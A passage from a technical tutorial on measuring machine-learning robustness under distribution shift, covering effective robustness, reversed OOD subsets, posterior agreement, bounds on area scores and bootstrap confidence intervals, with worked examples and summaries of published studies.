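Suppose the fitted line is logit(OOD) = 0.9 logit(ID) − 0.8. A model with an ID accuracy of 0.80 has a logit of 1.386, so the line predicts an OOD logit of 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.8 = 0.448, or an accuracy of 0.610. If the model reaches 0.65 on OOD data, its effective robustness is +0.040. Of the two models from the first section, the one that falls from 0.80 to 0.75 would get +0.140, and the one that falls from 0.90 to 0.76 would get just below zero.

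Retention can mislead, as the same line shows. A model exactly on this line keeps 65% of its accuracy under shift if its ID accuracy is 0.60, 76% if it is 0.80 and 91% if it is 0.95. Ranking by retention would therefore make the most accurate model the most robust, although none of the three does better under shift than the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

Effective robustness compares a model with a particular group of baseline models, and the ranking can depend on that group. Take the average accuracy of models A, B and C under light blur, from level 1 to level 2. Level 0 has to stay out because it is the ID test. The table compares two possible lines with the same slope of 0.9:

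| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, levels 1 to 2 | 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.950 | C, A, B |
| Effective robustness, intercept −0.8 | −0.014 | +0.183 | +0.086 | B, C, A |
| Effective robustness, intercept 0 | −0.084 | +0.001 | +0.016 | C, B, A |

The three models' results are the same in both rows, but the intercept changes how B compares with a typical model of the same clean accuracy, 0.75. With an intercept of −0.8, the typical model falls to 0.547 under light blur, so B's 0.730 is unusually high. With an intercept of 0, it falls only to 0.729, which is almost the same as B's result.

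### The trends of 2020 and 2021

Taori and colleagues fitted their lines to 78 standard classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their OOD tests focused on natural shifts, which consist of unmodified photographs. Researchers built one of these test sets, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure for collecting ImageNet. The line explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of the variation on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

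Most robustness interventions produced no effective robustness to these natural shifts. Where accuracy under shift improved, higher ID accuracy often explained the gain. The main exception was training on much more data, but the effect was small. A network trained on 11,000 categories reached 2.1 percentage points of effective robustness, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had −0.23 points. Robustness to synthetic shifts such as blur and noise predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best, so an area score for blur shouldn't replace measurements of performance at a new location or with a new camera.

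An intervention can also raise effective robustness while making a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy with the intervention minus its OOD accuracy without it. One of their tests used the worst frame from a short stretch of video. On this test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less between ordinary frames and the worst frame than expected from their accuracy on ordinary frames, but adversarial training had lowered their accuracy on ordinary frames so much that a user would have been better off without it.

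Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how widely such trends hold. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted OOD against ID accuracy on the probit scale, a close relative of the logit scale. These are some of their results, where an R² of 1 means that all models lie exactly on the line:

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
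|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same distribution moved it along the line. This regularity is much stronger than the theorem on statistical distances, which only limits how far OOD accuracy can fall below ID accuracy. For many shifts, ranking models by OOD accuracy therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by ID accuracy, so an area score for such a shift largely measures general skill.

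Under some shifts, models' ID and OOD accuracies don't fall along a line. On Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove this spread. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also gave irregular results. An evaluator learns little by subtracting a fitted line's prediction from such data, because ID accuracy hardly helps to predict OOD accuracy. She should therefore publish the quality of the fit along with the effective robustness. On Camelyon17, the plain OOD accuracies are more informative than effective robustness.

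### Models trained on different data

The calculation needs an ID test set, and the choice is obvious only if all models had the same training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust than the ImageNet models when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but less robust when it was measured on a test set drawn from YFCC.

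This happens because a model does worse on an ID test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower OOD accuracy, which is easier to exceed. Suppose model X, trained on ImageNet, scores 0.80 on ImageNet and 0.70 on YFCC, while model Y, trained on YFCC, scores 0.70 on ImageNet and 0.80 on YFCC. Both score 0.65 on the OOD data. If the line from the worked example holds for both ID tests, X has an effective robustness of +0.040 and Y has +0.159 with ImageNet as the ID test. With YFCC as the ID test, the two values are swapped.

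Shi and colleagues propose to use both ID accuracies at once. Instead of a line, the evaluator fits a plane on the logit scale:

$$\text{ER}=P_{\text{OOD}}-\text{expit}\big(w_1\,\text{logit}(P_1)+w_2\,\text{logit}(P_2)+b\big)$$

Here P₁ and P₂ are the accuracies on the two ID test sets. With equal weights of 0.45 and the same intercept, X and Y both get a predicted accuracy of 0.551 and tie at +0.099. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They did this for ImageNet and YFCC, and again for ImageNet and LAION, another collection of captioned images. The table gives the average effective robustness over four OOD test sets, in percentage points:

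| Models | ImageNet accuracy only | Both ID accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in the YFCC comparison | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, in the LAION comparison | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The YFCC and LAION models are CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. Earlier studies described these models as exceptionally robust, but most of that advantage disappears here.

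Adding a second predictor never worsens the fit to the same models, so results on models outside the fit are more convincing. Shi and colleagues downloaded models trained on LAION from another project, and adding the second predictor reduced the models' average effective robustness from 22.6 to 1.3 points. It was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions of objects, so the two predictors don't explain everything.

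LAION can be better training data than ImageNet even when the value is near zero. On a test set of sketches, LAION models were on average 8.7 points above the line based on ImageNet accuracy, and ImageNet models were 7.6 points below it. Someone who wants to sort sketches should therefore expect a LAION model to do much better than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If LAION contains many drawings, the second ID test partly measures skill with drawings, and controlling for it removes this benefit from the score. That is appropriate for judging whether a training method makes models robust to unfamiliar data, but not for choosing a model.

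The repair also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which excludes models with private training data. Shi and colleagues mention that a model trained on a very large dataset may already be familiar with the "OOD" test images.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

A spurious correlation is a cue that helps on the training distribution but misleads elsewhere, like the red tags on faulty machine parts in the factory example. If models relied heavily on such cues, those with the best ID accuracy should often do worse on OOD data. Many researchers therefore took the rising lines as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, object that each point on these plots averages all the OOD examples, which may include many on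 which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

Their method, OODSelect, searches for such examples without using any information about what the examples show. Salaudeen and colleagues train hundreds or thousands of models on the ID data and record which OOD examples each model gets right. In the resulting table Z, the entry for model i and example j is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The search gives every example a number sⱼ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the example belongs to the subset. For a subset of size S, it minimizes

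$$\text{corr}\!\left(a,\;\frac{Zs}{\sum_j s_j}\right)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here, a is the list of the models' ID accuracies and Zs/Σsⱼ is the list of their accuracies on the subset, both on the probit scale. The first term is the correlation between the two lists, and the second keeps the subset close to the intended size.

A search like this could overfit to chance patterns in individual models' answers. To prevent that, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to choose its settings, then calculated the final correlations on the remaining 20%.

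The most striking result comes from about 1,800 models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image shows any abnormality. Across all 71,433 OOD images, which came from a fifth collection, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. A longer table in the same paper gives 0.85 and −0.46 for the same sizes, so the strength of the reversal is uncertain, but the subset's correlation is clearly negative in both cases. For subsets of 10,000 to 30,000 images, the correlation was close to −1, and at 60,000 it was about zero.

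Salaudeen and colleagues count a subset as reversed if its correlation is −0.3 or lower. The next table shows the largest such subset they report for each dataset, with figures from the longer table. The last two columns are controls of the same size, one chosen at random and one made up of the examples that the most models got wrong:

| OOD data | All examples | Size of subset | Selected subset | Selected subset, rank correlation | Random | Most misclassified |
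|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS photographs | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
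| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The random subsets keep the original correlation, so using fewer examples doesn't reverse it. The most misclassified examples test whether the selected subsets are merely difficult. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the correlation on these misclassified examples as near zero, but this is true only of small subsets. For up to 1,000 X-rays it is 0.00, presumably because no model gets any of them right, which leaves nothing to correlate. For 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays it is between −0.30 and −0.44, so difficulty may explain part of the reversal at those sizes, but it can't explain all of it, because the selected subsets of the same sizes have correlations of −0.95 or below.

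The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. It also shows the reversal for X-rays, comments, VLCS and wildlife, and more weakly for hospital 4, but it is positive for hospital 5 and PACS. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions are the same with either measure, but the reversals for hospital 5 and PACS probably depend on a few outlying models. In PACS, even the ordinary correlation reverses only on a small subset.

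### What a selected subset can prove

One objection is that anyone can reverse a ranking by choosing the test data. Suppose the developer of the photo app compares two models on 1,000 OOD photographs. Both models get 600 right, only the better model gets another 250 right, and only the worse model gets the remaining 150 right. The better model leads by 850 to 750. If the developer removes 101 of the 250 photographs that only the better model gets right, the worse model leads by 750 to 749 on the remaining photographs, which are about 90% of the original set. She learns nothing about spurious correlations by doing this.

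Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a subset with a negative correlation need not exist for a large population of models, because it has to contain groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy systematically do worse. They test this with held-out models. If the two models in the example differed on those photographs by chance, there would be no reason to expect a new pair to repeat the pattern, and the better model should still be more accurate on the remaining 899. In the X-ray data, the reversal persisted in hundreds of models not used in the search. It weakened but didn't disappear when the held-out models came from different families of networks.

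The selected examples also follow some recognisable patterns. In the wildlife photographs, the search tended to select bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, and to leave out those centred in the picture in daylight. Among the X-rays, one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the selected subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). Searches for subsets of different sizes shared more examples than chance would predict.

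This is good evidence that the rising line doesn't hold for every part of the OOD data, but weaker evidence about the cause. Wrong labels could have a similar effect, because a better model gives the true answer more often, which is scored as a mistake. Held-out models would show this pattern too. The control with misclassified examples only partly addresses label errors, since the search can also pick mislabelled examples that many weak models get "right".

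The reversal on 77% of the X-rays may come from a minority of those images, with all models doing about equally well on the rest. That minority can produce the negative correlation once the search has removed the 16,433 images that favour better models most. So the reversal doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients. The correlation also gives only the direction and regularity of the trend, not its size. With a correlation of −0.99, better models could be losing half a percentage point or 20.

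The finding means that the baseline for effective robustness is an average over a particular mix of examples. If a hospital's patients resembled the selected subset, its baseline would slope downwards. A model with high ID accuracy would then have a low predicted OOD accuracy, and could count as effectively robust just by doing less badly than predicted. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend running their search on every new OOD benchmark and using large reversed subsets as separate tests. The search can require up to 4,200 trained models per dataset, though they have published the subsets they found.

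### Two properties of a robustness measure

Carvalho and colleagues start by proposing two properties that a measure of robustness should have. It should never rise as the shift grows, and it should distinguish models only by their response to the shift. They deliberately do not define either property mathematically, but the scores in use can still be tested against them.

The area score usually has the first property. If the evaluator extends the shift range S a little, the score changes at the rate

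$$\frac{d}{dS}\left(\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S P(s)\,ds\right)=\frac{P(S)-\text{area score}}{S}$$

so it falls as long as accuracy at the end of the range is below the average so far. This is always true of a falling curve, but not of the detectors that found enlarged objects easier than the originals. Retention behaves in the same way, because its divisor doesn't depend on the range.

Effective robustness can rise even when accuracy falls. Suppose baseline models with model B's clean accuracy of 0.75 reach 0.74, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.35 at blur levels 1 to 4. B reaches 0.74, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.60, so its effective robustness grows from 0 to 0.02, 0.13 and 0.25. These values correctly measure how unusual B is compared with the baseline models, but they don't mean that B becomes more robust under heavier blur.

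Three extreme classifiers test the second property. One is always right, one always gives the same answer, and one makes a new random guess for every photograph. The first two don't respond to shift at all, so a measure with the second property should give them the same score. The guessing classifier's answers change whenever it sees a photograph again, so it should score lower. With ten equally frequent classes and the line from the worked example, the scores are:

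| Classifier | Area score | Retention | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Same answer every time | 0.100 | 1.000 | +0.041 |
| New guess every time | 0.100 | 1.000 | +0.041 |

All three scores fail. The area score differs between the two stable classifiers because one is far more accurate. Retention is the same for both, but it is also the same for the guessing classifier. Effective robustness is higher for the two useless classifiers than for the perfect one, because the line isn't adjusted for the chance level and predicts an accuracy of only 0.059 for a model that starts at 0.10. No other formula based on accuracy alone would pass, because the classifier that repeats one answer and the one that guesses have identical performance curves.

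Carvalho and colleagues therefore propose a measure that ignores the correct labels, called posterior agreement. It compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the classes for each original example and for its shifted version. With N examples and K classes, it is

$$\text{PA}=\max_{\beta\ge 0}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(K\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_i'(j)\,p_i''(j)\Big)$$

where p′ and p″ are the probabilities before and after the shift. The constant β controls how strongly the probabilities concentrate on the model's preferred class. A high β helps when the model prefers the same class both times, and hurts when it changes its answer. The maximum lies between 0 and log K.

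A simple case shows what this measures. Suppose there are two classes, the model is equally confident about every example, and the shift changes its answer on a share m of them, where m is at most one half. The maximum then works out as

$$\text{PA}=\log 2+m\log m+(1-m)\log(1-m)$$

This is 0.693 if no answers change, 0.368 if 10% change, and 0 if half change. The classifier that is always right and the classifier that always gives the same answer both get 0.693, and the one that guesses gets about 0, as the second property requires.

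Carvalho and colleagues' results are more mixed. Under adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10, the share of failed attacks made an undefended network look better than it was, especially when the attacker changed only a few images, whereas posterior agreement consistently showed that it was weak. In another test, they altered up to five features of handwritten digits, such as colour, position and size. When all five had changed, accuracy was lower, but posterior agreement stayed about the same or rose slightly. In this test, therefore, accuracy has the first property, but posterior agreement, their own measure, doesn't strictly have it.

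Posterior agreement also helped choose between versions of a model saved during training. When the training data contained misleading cues, choosing by posterior agreement instead of validation accuracy improved accuracy under shift by up to 16.6 percentage points, though in a few cases it lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 points. But the measure can't serve as the only score, because a model that always gives the same answer gets the highest possible value. The second property requires a measure to ignore accuracy, which a buyer needs to know about, so it in effect rules out a single score for choosing models.

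### Performance before, during and after a shift

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and it may keep learning after conditions change. If it does, its performance depends on the time since the shift as well as the amount of shift. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of attempts, drops to 30% when the shift occurs and recovers to 85% after a long period of further learning. Another starts at 60%, drops to 50% and soon returns to 60%. The first agent succeeds more often before the shift and at the end, but the second loses less and recovers faster.

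*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shift adaptation score for such cases. The score combines performance before the shift, after it and at the end of the test with the time the agent takes to recover and the amount it regains. The paper reports the immediate impact of the shift separately, so a reader can tell an agent that never lost much from one that lost a lot and learned quickly. The score includes performance before the shift, so it doesn't depend only on how skilled the agent is afterwards. But combining five quantities in one number again requires deciding how much each counts.

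Wibowo and colleagues also specify which part of the agent's interaction with its environment has changed: the starting situation, what the agent observes, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the environment responds, or how it assigns rewards. In their experiments with three learning methods in a simple grid world, the ranking of the methods depended on which part changed, and no method was best for every change. So even after adjusting for earlier performance, how well an agent adapts to one kind of shift doesn't show how well it adapts in general.

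## Bounds, uncertainty and what the score permits one to say

Model A's area score of 0.744 is an estimate from only five levels of blur and a limited number of photographs. Before drawing conclusions from it, a reader needs to know which values were possible and how far the true value could be from the published one.

### Possible values and clipping

An area score is an average of accuracies, so it lies between 0 and 1. Normalised scores have other limits:

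| Score | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area score | 0 | 1 |
| Chance-corrected area score, ten classes | −0.11 | 1 |
| Chance-corrected area score, two classes | −1 | 1 |
| Retention | 0 | 1/P(0) |
| Error rate under shift divided by clean error rate | 0 | 1/clean error rate |

Retention exceeds 1 if the shift makes the task easier on average. The upper limit is 1.05 for model A and 1.33 for model B, because B has more room to improve. In the object detection tests of Zlotnikov and colleagues, enlarged objects were easier to detect. One detector also reached a relative area of 1.05 when a plain colour replaced the background, although every detector reported at least 9% fewer objects in that test.

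An evaluator who wants all scores to lie between 0 and 1 may clip them, replacing any value outside this range with the nearest endpoint. Clipping at 1 hides cases where a supposed shift made the task easier, which may be a sign that level 0 is not really the unshifted data. It also hides how much an easy test raised the average.

Clipping at 0 can do more damage. In the factory example, a model that relied on the red tags was right 90% of the time in the training factories and 10% of the time in the test factory. With two equally frequent classes, its chance-corrected scores are 0.80 and −0.80, which average to 0. Clipping the negative score raises the average to 0.40, so a model that is right half the time overall looks much better than guessing. Clipping also removes information the developer could use, because a score so far below chance suggests a misleading cue rather than a lack of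 information.

Clipping also turns random error into bias. A model that guesses among ten classes has a true corrected score of 0. If each test contains 100 photographs, nearly half of the measured scores will be negative, and raising them to 0 lifts the average to about 0.013. It is therefore better to publish and average the unclipped values.

### Limits on the area

Simple arithmetic sets four limits on what a score implies. These limits are not published results, and each is only as reliable as its assumptions.

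One limit concerns the gaps between tested levels. If accuracy never rises with shift, then within each strip it can't be higher than at the left-hand edge or lower than at the right-hand edge. The true area must therefore satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(s_i)(s_i-s_{i-1})\;\le\;\int_0^S P(s)\,ds\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(s_{i-1})(s_i-s_{i-1})$$

Dividing by the length of the range gives these limits for equally spaced levels:

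| Model | Lowest area score | Trapezoidal estimate | Highest area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.675 | 0.744 | 0.813 |
| B | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| C | 0.638 | 0.744 | 0.850 |

The tested levels alone therefore don't determine whether A or B has the larger area. A's true score would be close to 0.675 if its accuracy dropped just after each tested level, and B's would be close to 0.723 if its accuracy dropped just before the next one. Such sudden drops are unlikely for blur, but they are possible for shifts with a threshold, such as inputs growing past a language model's maximum length.

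Testing more levels narrows these limits, but testing more photographs at the same levels doesn't, because with n equal strips the distance between the limits is (P(0) − P(S))/n. If the trapezoidal estimates stayed at 0.744 and 0.704, nine strips instead of four would be enough to show that A has the larger area. The assumption that the curve falls also needs checking. Zlotnikov and colleagues' detectors did best in the middle of the background scale, and if a curve peaks between two tested levels, the true area under it can be above the upper limit.

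A similar calculation covers shifts beyond the tested range. Suppose the developer learns that some users' photographs are blurred up to level 6, and assumes that accuracy between levels 4 and 6 lies between chance and its last measured value. For a longer range T and chance level c, the new score then satisfies

$$\frac{S\cdot\text{score}+(T-S)\,c}{T}\;\le\;\text{score}_T\;\le\;\frac{S\cdot\text{score}+(T-S)\,P(S)}{T}$$

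Assuming the trapezoidal estimates for levels 0 to 4 are correct, A would score between 0.529 and 0.629, and B between 0.503 and 0.669. C is at chance at level 4, so its score would be 0.529. Under these assumptions, A can't score below C, but B could come first or last. B's interval is wider than A's because B's accuracy at level 4 is further above chance. If we also allow for error in the estimates between tested levels, the intervals widen to 0.483–0.675 for A and 0.490–0.682 for B.

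### Limits on what the area implies

A reader who sees only a score and the clean accuracy can still limit how much of the range has poor accuracy. Let q be the share of the range where accuracy is at or below some value t. If accuracy never exceeds P(0), the score can be at most qt + (1 − q)P(0), and solving for q gives

$$q\le\frac{P(0)-\text{score}}{P(0)-t}$$

For A and C with t = 0.5, the limit is 0.206/0.45, or 46%. If accuracy changes linearly between the levels, the actual shares are 12.5% for A and 22% for C. The limit is loose because it has to hold even for a worst-case curve that stays at 0.95 and then drops straight to 0.50. The limit for B is 18.5%, although its accuracy never falls to 0.50 in the tested range.

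The formula shows that a release criterion based on the area score guarantees little. A rule that requires a score of 0.70 would accept a model with a clean accuracy of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.50 over more than half of the range. To ensure that a model with the same clean accuracy has an accuracy of 0.50 or less over no more than a tenth of the range, the developer would have to require a score of at least 0.905. Setting a minimum accuracy at each level would be simpler.

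Limits of this type don't cover a kind of shift that nobody tested. Two models could give the same answers as A to every blurred photograph, yet one could always be wrong in fog and the other always right. No calculation from the blur results could distinguish either model from A. Results for four kinds of shift don't restrict the result for a fifth either. If the developer added a fifth kind with equal weight, the average could be anywhere from 0.569 to 0.769 for A, 0.561 to 0.761 for B and 0.589 to 0.789 for C, so any of the three could come first.

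Real models can also fail on shifts that seem close to the tested ones. *VITA* (2022), a paper on data augmentation, describes an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) couldn't recognise images with uniform white noise, although the two kinds of noise look alike to people. An evaluator may have good evidence that results carry over from one kind of shift to another, but that evidence has to come from outside the score.

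### Sampling error

The score would also change if the developer tested different photographs. Because she blurs the same photographs at every level, her five accuracies are not independent.

The easiest way to allow for this is to compute an area score for each photograph. Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the model sorts photograph i correctly at level j and 0 otherwise, and let wⱼ be the weight of the level. Then

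$$z_i=\sum_j w_j\,y_{ij},\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\text{sd}(z)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose the developer has 1,000 photographs, and A gets any photograph it misclassifies at one level wrong at all higher levels too. The standard error of A's score is then 0.0096, which gives a 95% interval of 0.725 to 0.763. Treating the levels as five separate samples would give a standard error of 0.0059 and an interval of 0.732 to 0.755, which is too narrow. In this example, the gaps between tested levels leave more uncertainty than the choice of photographs.

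For more complicated scores, evaluators use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw 1,000 photographs at random from the 1,000 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers for each drawn photograph, at every level and from every model.
3. Recompute the whole score, including any normalisation.
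4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Keeping each photograph's answers together matters most for ratios. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, resamples the numerator and denominator of each ratio together. Model B's retention of 0.938 has a standard error of about 0.006 if B's mistakes persist at higher levels as A's do. Drawing separate photographs for the area score and the clean accuracy would raise the standard error to 0.025, because the two would no longer vary together.

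Testing two models on the same photographs also makes their comparison more precise. If the same photographs are hard for models A and B, the 95% interval for A's lead of 0.040 is 0.027 to 0.053 when both are tested on the same set, but 0.007 to 0.073 when each is tested on its own set of 1,000. Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap loses this precision, so the evaluator should compute an interval for the difference.

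### What to resample

The photographs may not be independent. Ten pictures of the same dog on the same afternoon contain less information than ten pictures of different dogs. The segmentation study had 681 colonoscopy images from 273 video sequences, and it checked its intervals by resampling whole sequences. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which tests whether image classifiers keep relying on visual cues after those cues are removed, resamples source images instead of image-cue pairs for the same reason. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025), experiments on surgical videos showed that ignoring such groupings can understate uncertainty and change the ranking of algorithms.

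Robotics provides a recent example of an interval for a combined robustness score. In *HOG-WAM*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a robot control model to predict future camera images and the outlines of objects in them. They compared it with FastWAM, an otherwise similar model, on LIBERO Plus, a simulated benchmark with 10,030 variants of 40 manipulation tasks. The variants change the lighting, background, camera position and other conditions. The overall success rate was 74.49% for FastWAM and 75.26% for the new model.

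Dong and colleagues resampled the source tasks with all their variants. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only for sensor noise, not for the overall score. The separate results show why the overall figure is hard to interpret:

| Kind of change | Variants | FastWAM | HOG-WAM | Difference in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 74.14% | 78.89% | +76 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 64.60% | 68.67% | +65 |
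| Object layout | 1,525 | 76.39% | 76.46% | +1 |
| Language | 1,537 | 73.78% | 73.65% | −2 |
| Robot initialisation | 1,550 | 76.32% | 76.06% | −4 |
| Background | 1,076 | 67.94% | 65.24% | −29 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 90.89% | 88.35% | −29 |
| All | 10,030 | 74.49% | 75.26% | +78 |

Sensor noise accounts for 76 of the 78 additional successes. Over the other 8,429 variants, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

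Resampling whole tasks widens the interval for the camera viewpoint gain of 4.07 points enough to include zero, presumably because the gain varies a lot between tasks. If all 1,599 variants were independent, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 7.3 points. The wider interval is the right one for judging whether the method would help on new tasks of this type.

*HOG-WAM* also includes tests on a physical robot, in which neither model inserted a cylinder in 25 attempts with noisy camera images. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 13.3%, so the true rate could be more than one in ten. An interval calculated as the measured rate plus or minus two standard errors would have had no width, because the estimated standard error is zero when every attempt fails.

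*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three methods that adapt a classifier to the data it receives in use, testing them under 15 image corruptions at five severities. Its bootstrap resamples these 75 conditions rather than the images. All three methods clearly improved average accuracy, but their intervals overlapped so much that the paper treats their ranking as unsettled.

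Resampling the 75 conditions estimates how much the average depends on the selection of tests. But it treats the conditions as a random sample of possible shifts, when the benchmark's designers chose them deliberately. The five severities of a corruption such as fog are also not independent, so it would be better to resample the 15 corruptions, keeping each one's five severities together. Even then, the interval would only cover new corruptions that resemble the existing ones.

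### Variation between training runs

Retraining a model from a different random starting point produces a slightly different model. This variation matters to a researcher who claims that a training method improves robustness, because the improvement should appear when other people use the method. A developer who only wants to know how well one finished app works can ignore this variation.

If scores from different runs have a standard deviation of σ_run, an average over R runs on the same N photographs has a standard error of roughly

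$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{photo}}^2}{N}}$$

With three runs, a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, and a sampling error of 0.0096 for A, the combined standard error is 0.015. Even with unlimited photographs, it would be 0.012.

*Inference Dynamics* includes both sources of variation by resampling its three training runs and then the images within them. This is better than ignoring the runs, but three is a very small number to resample. On average, the bootstrap captures only two thirds of the run-to-run variance in a three-run mean, and one draw in nine consists of the same run three times.

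Other published intervals leave out the variation between training runs. *SymbolicArena* (2026), a benchmark for programs that search for formulas to fit data, resamples its 50 tasks but keeps the three recorded runs of each task fixed. The paper states that its intervals describe only the variation from resampling tasks and are not significance tests. Dong and colleagues' intervals describe only one trained version of each model.

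In the sensor-fault tests, Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and hyperparameter search with two more random seeds. The best model on each measure stayed the same. Training on artificial faults, one of the robustness methods, reduced degradation on traffic data in every run. On air pollution and wind power data, however, it helped in some runs and did harm in others, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

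### Tuning to the tested shifts

An interval is also valid only if the developer didn't choose the model by its score on the same test. Suppose she trains 20 equally good versions of the app and publishes the best score. If their sampling errors are independent with a standard error of 0.0096, the published score will be about 0.018 too high on average. She can correct this by testing that version again on new photographs.

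New photographs don't help if a developer has tuned the training to the tested kinds of blur. Benchmarks usually forbid training on the tested corruptions, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that this rule is too weak. One common augmentation shifts copies of a training image sideways and lays them over each other. The result looks like motion blur, and networks trained on it do better under motion blur even though their training data included none.

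Mintun and colleagues measured this similarity with the features of a fixed network. For each corruption, they found the most similar of 100,000 augmented samples. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, the distance to this sample predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. A small number of similar training images is enough to keep the error low. In one experiment, error under a type of noise stayed low until that noise had almost disappeared from the training data.

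They then created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that were least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before looking at the results of any augmentation, and adjusted the severities so that a network with ordinary training would find both sets about equally hard. The table shows average error rates in percent, and how far each method reduces the error compared with ordinary training:

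| Training method | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
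| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method helps less with the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, loses seven eighths of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. These two methods would look equally good from the ImageNet-C results alone. Five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation show no consistent decline, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

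The remaining gains are real, but they depend on which new corruptions the evaluator picks. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score about the same as ordinary training. DeepAugment does well on this set, but it did worst of the five networks that Laugros and colleagues tested on masked borders and obstructions.

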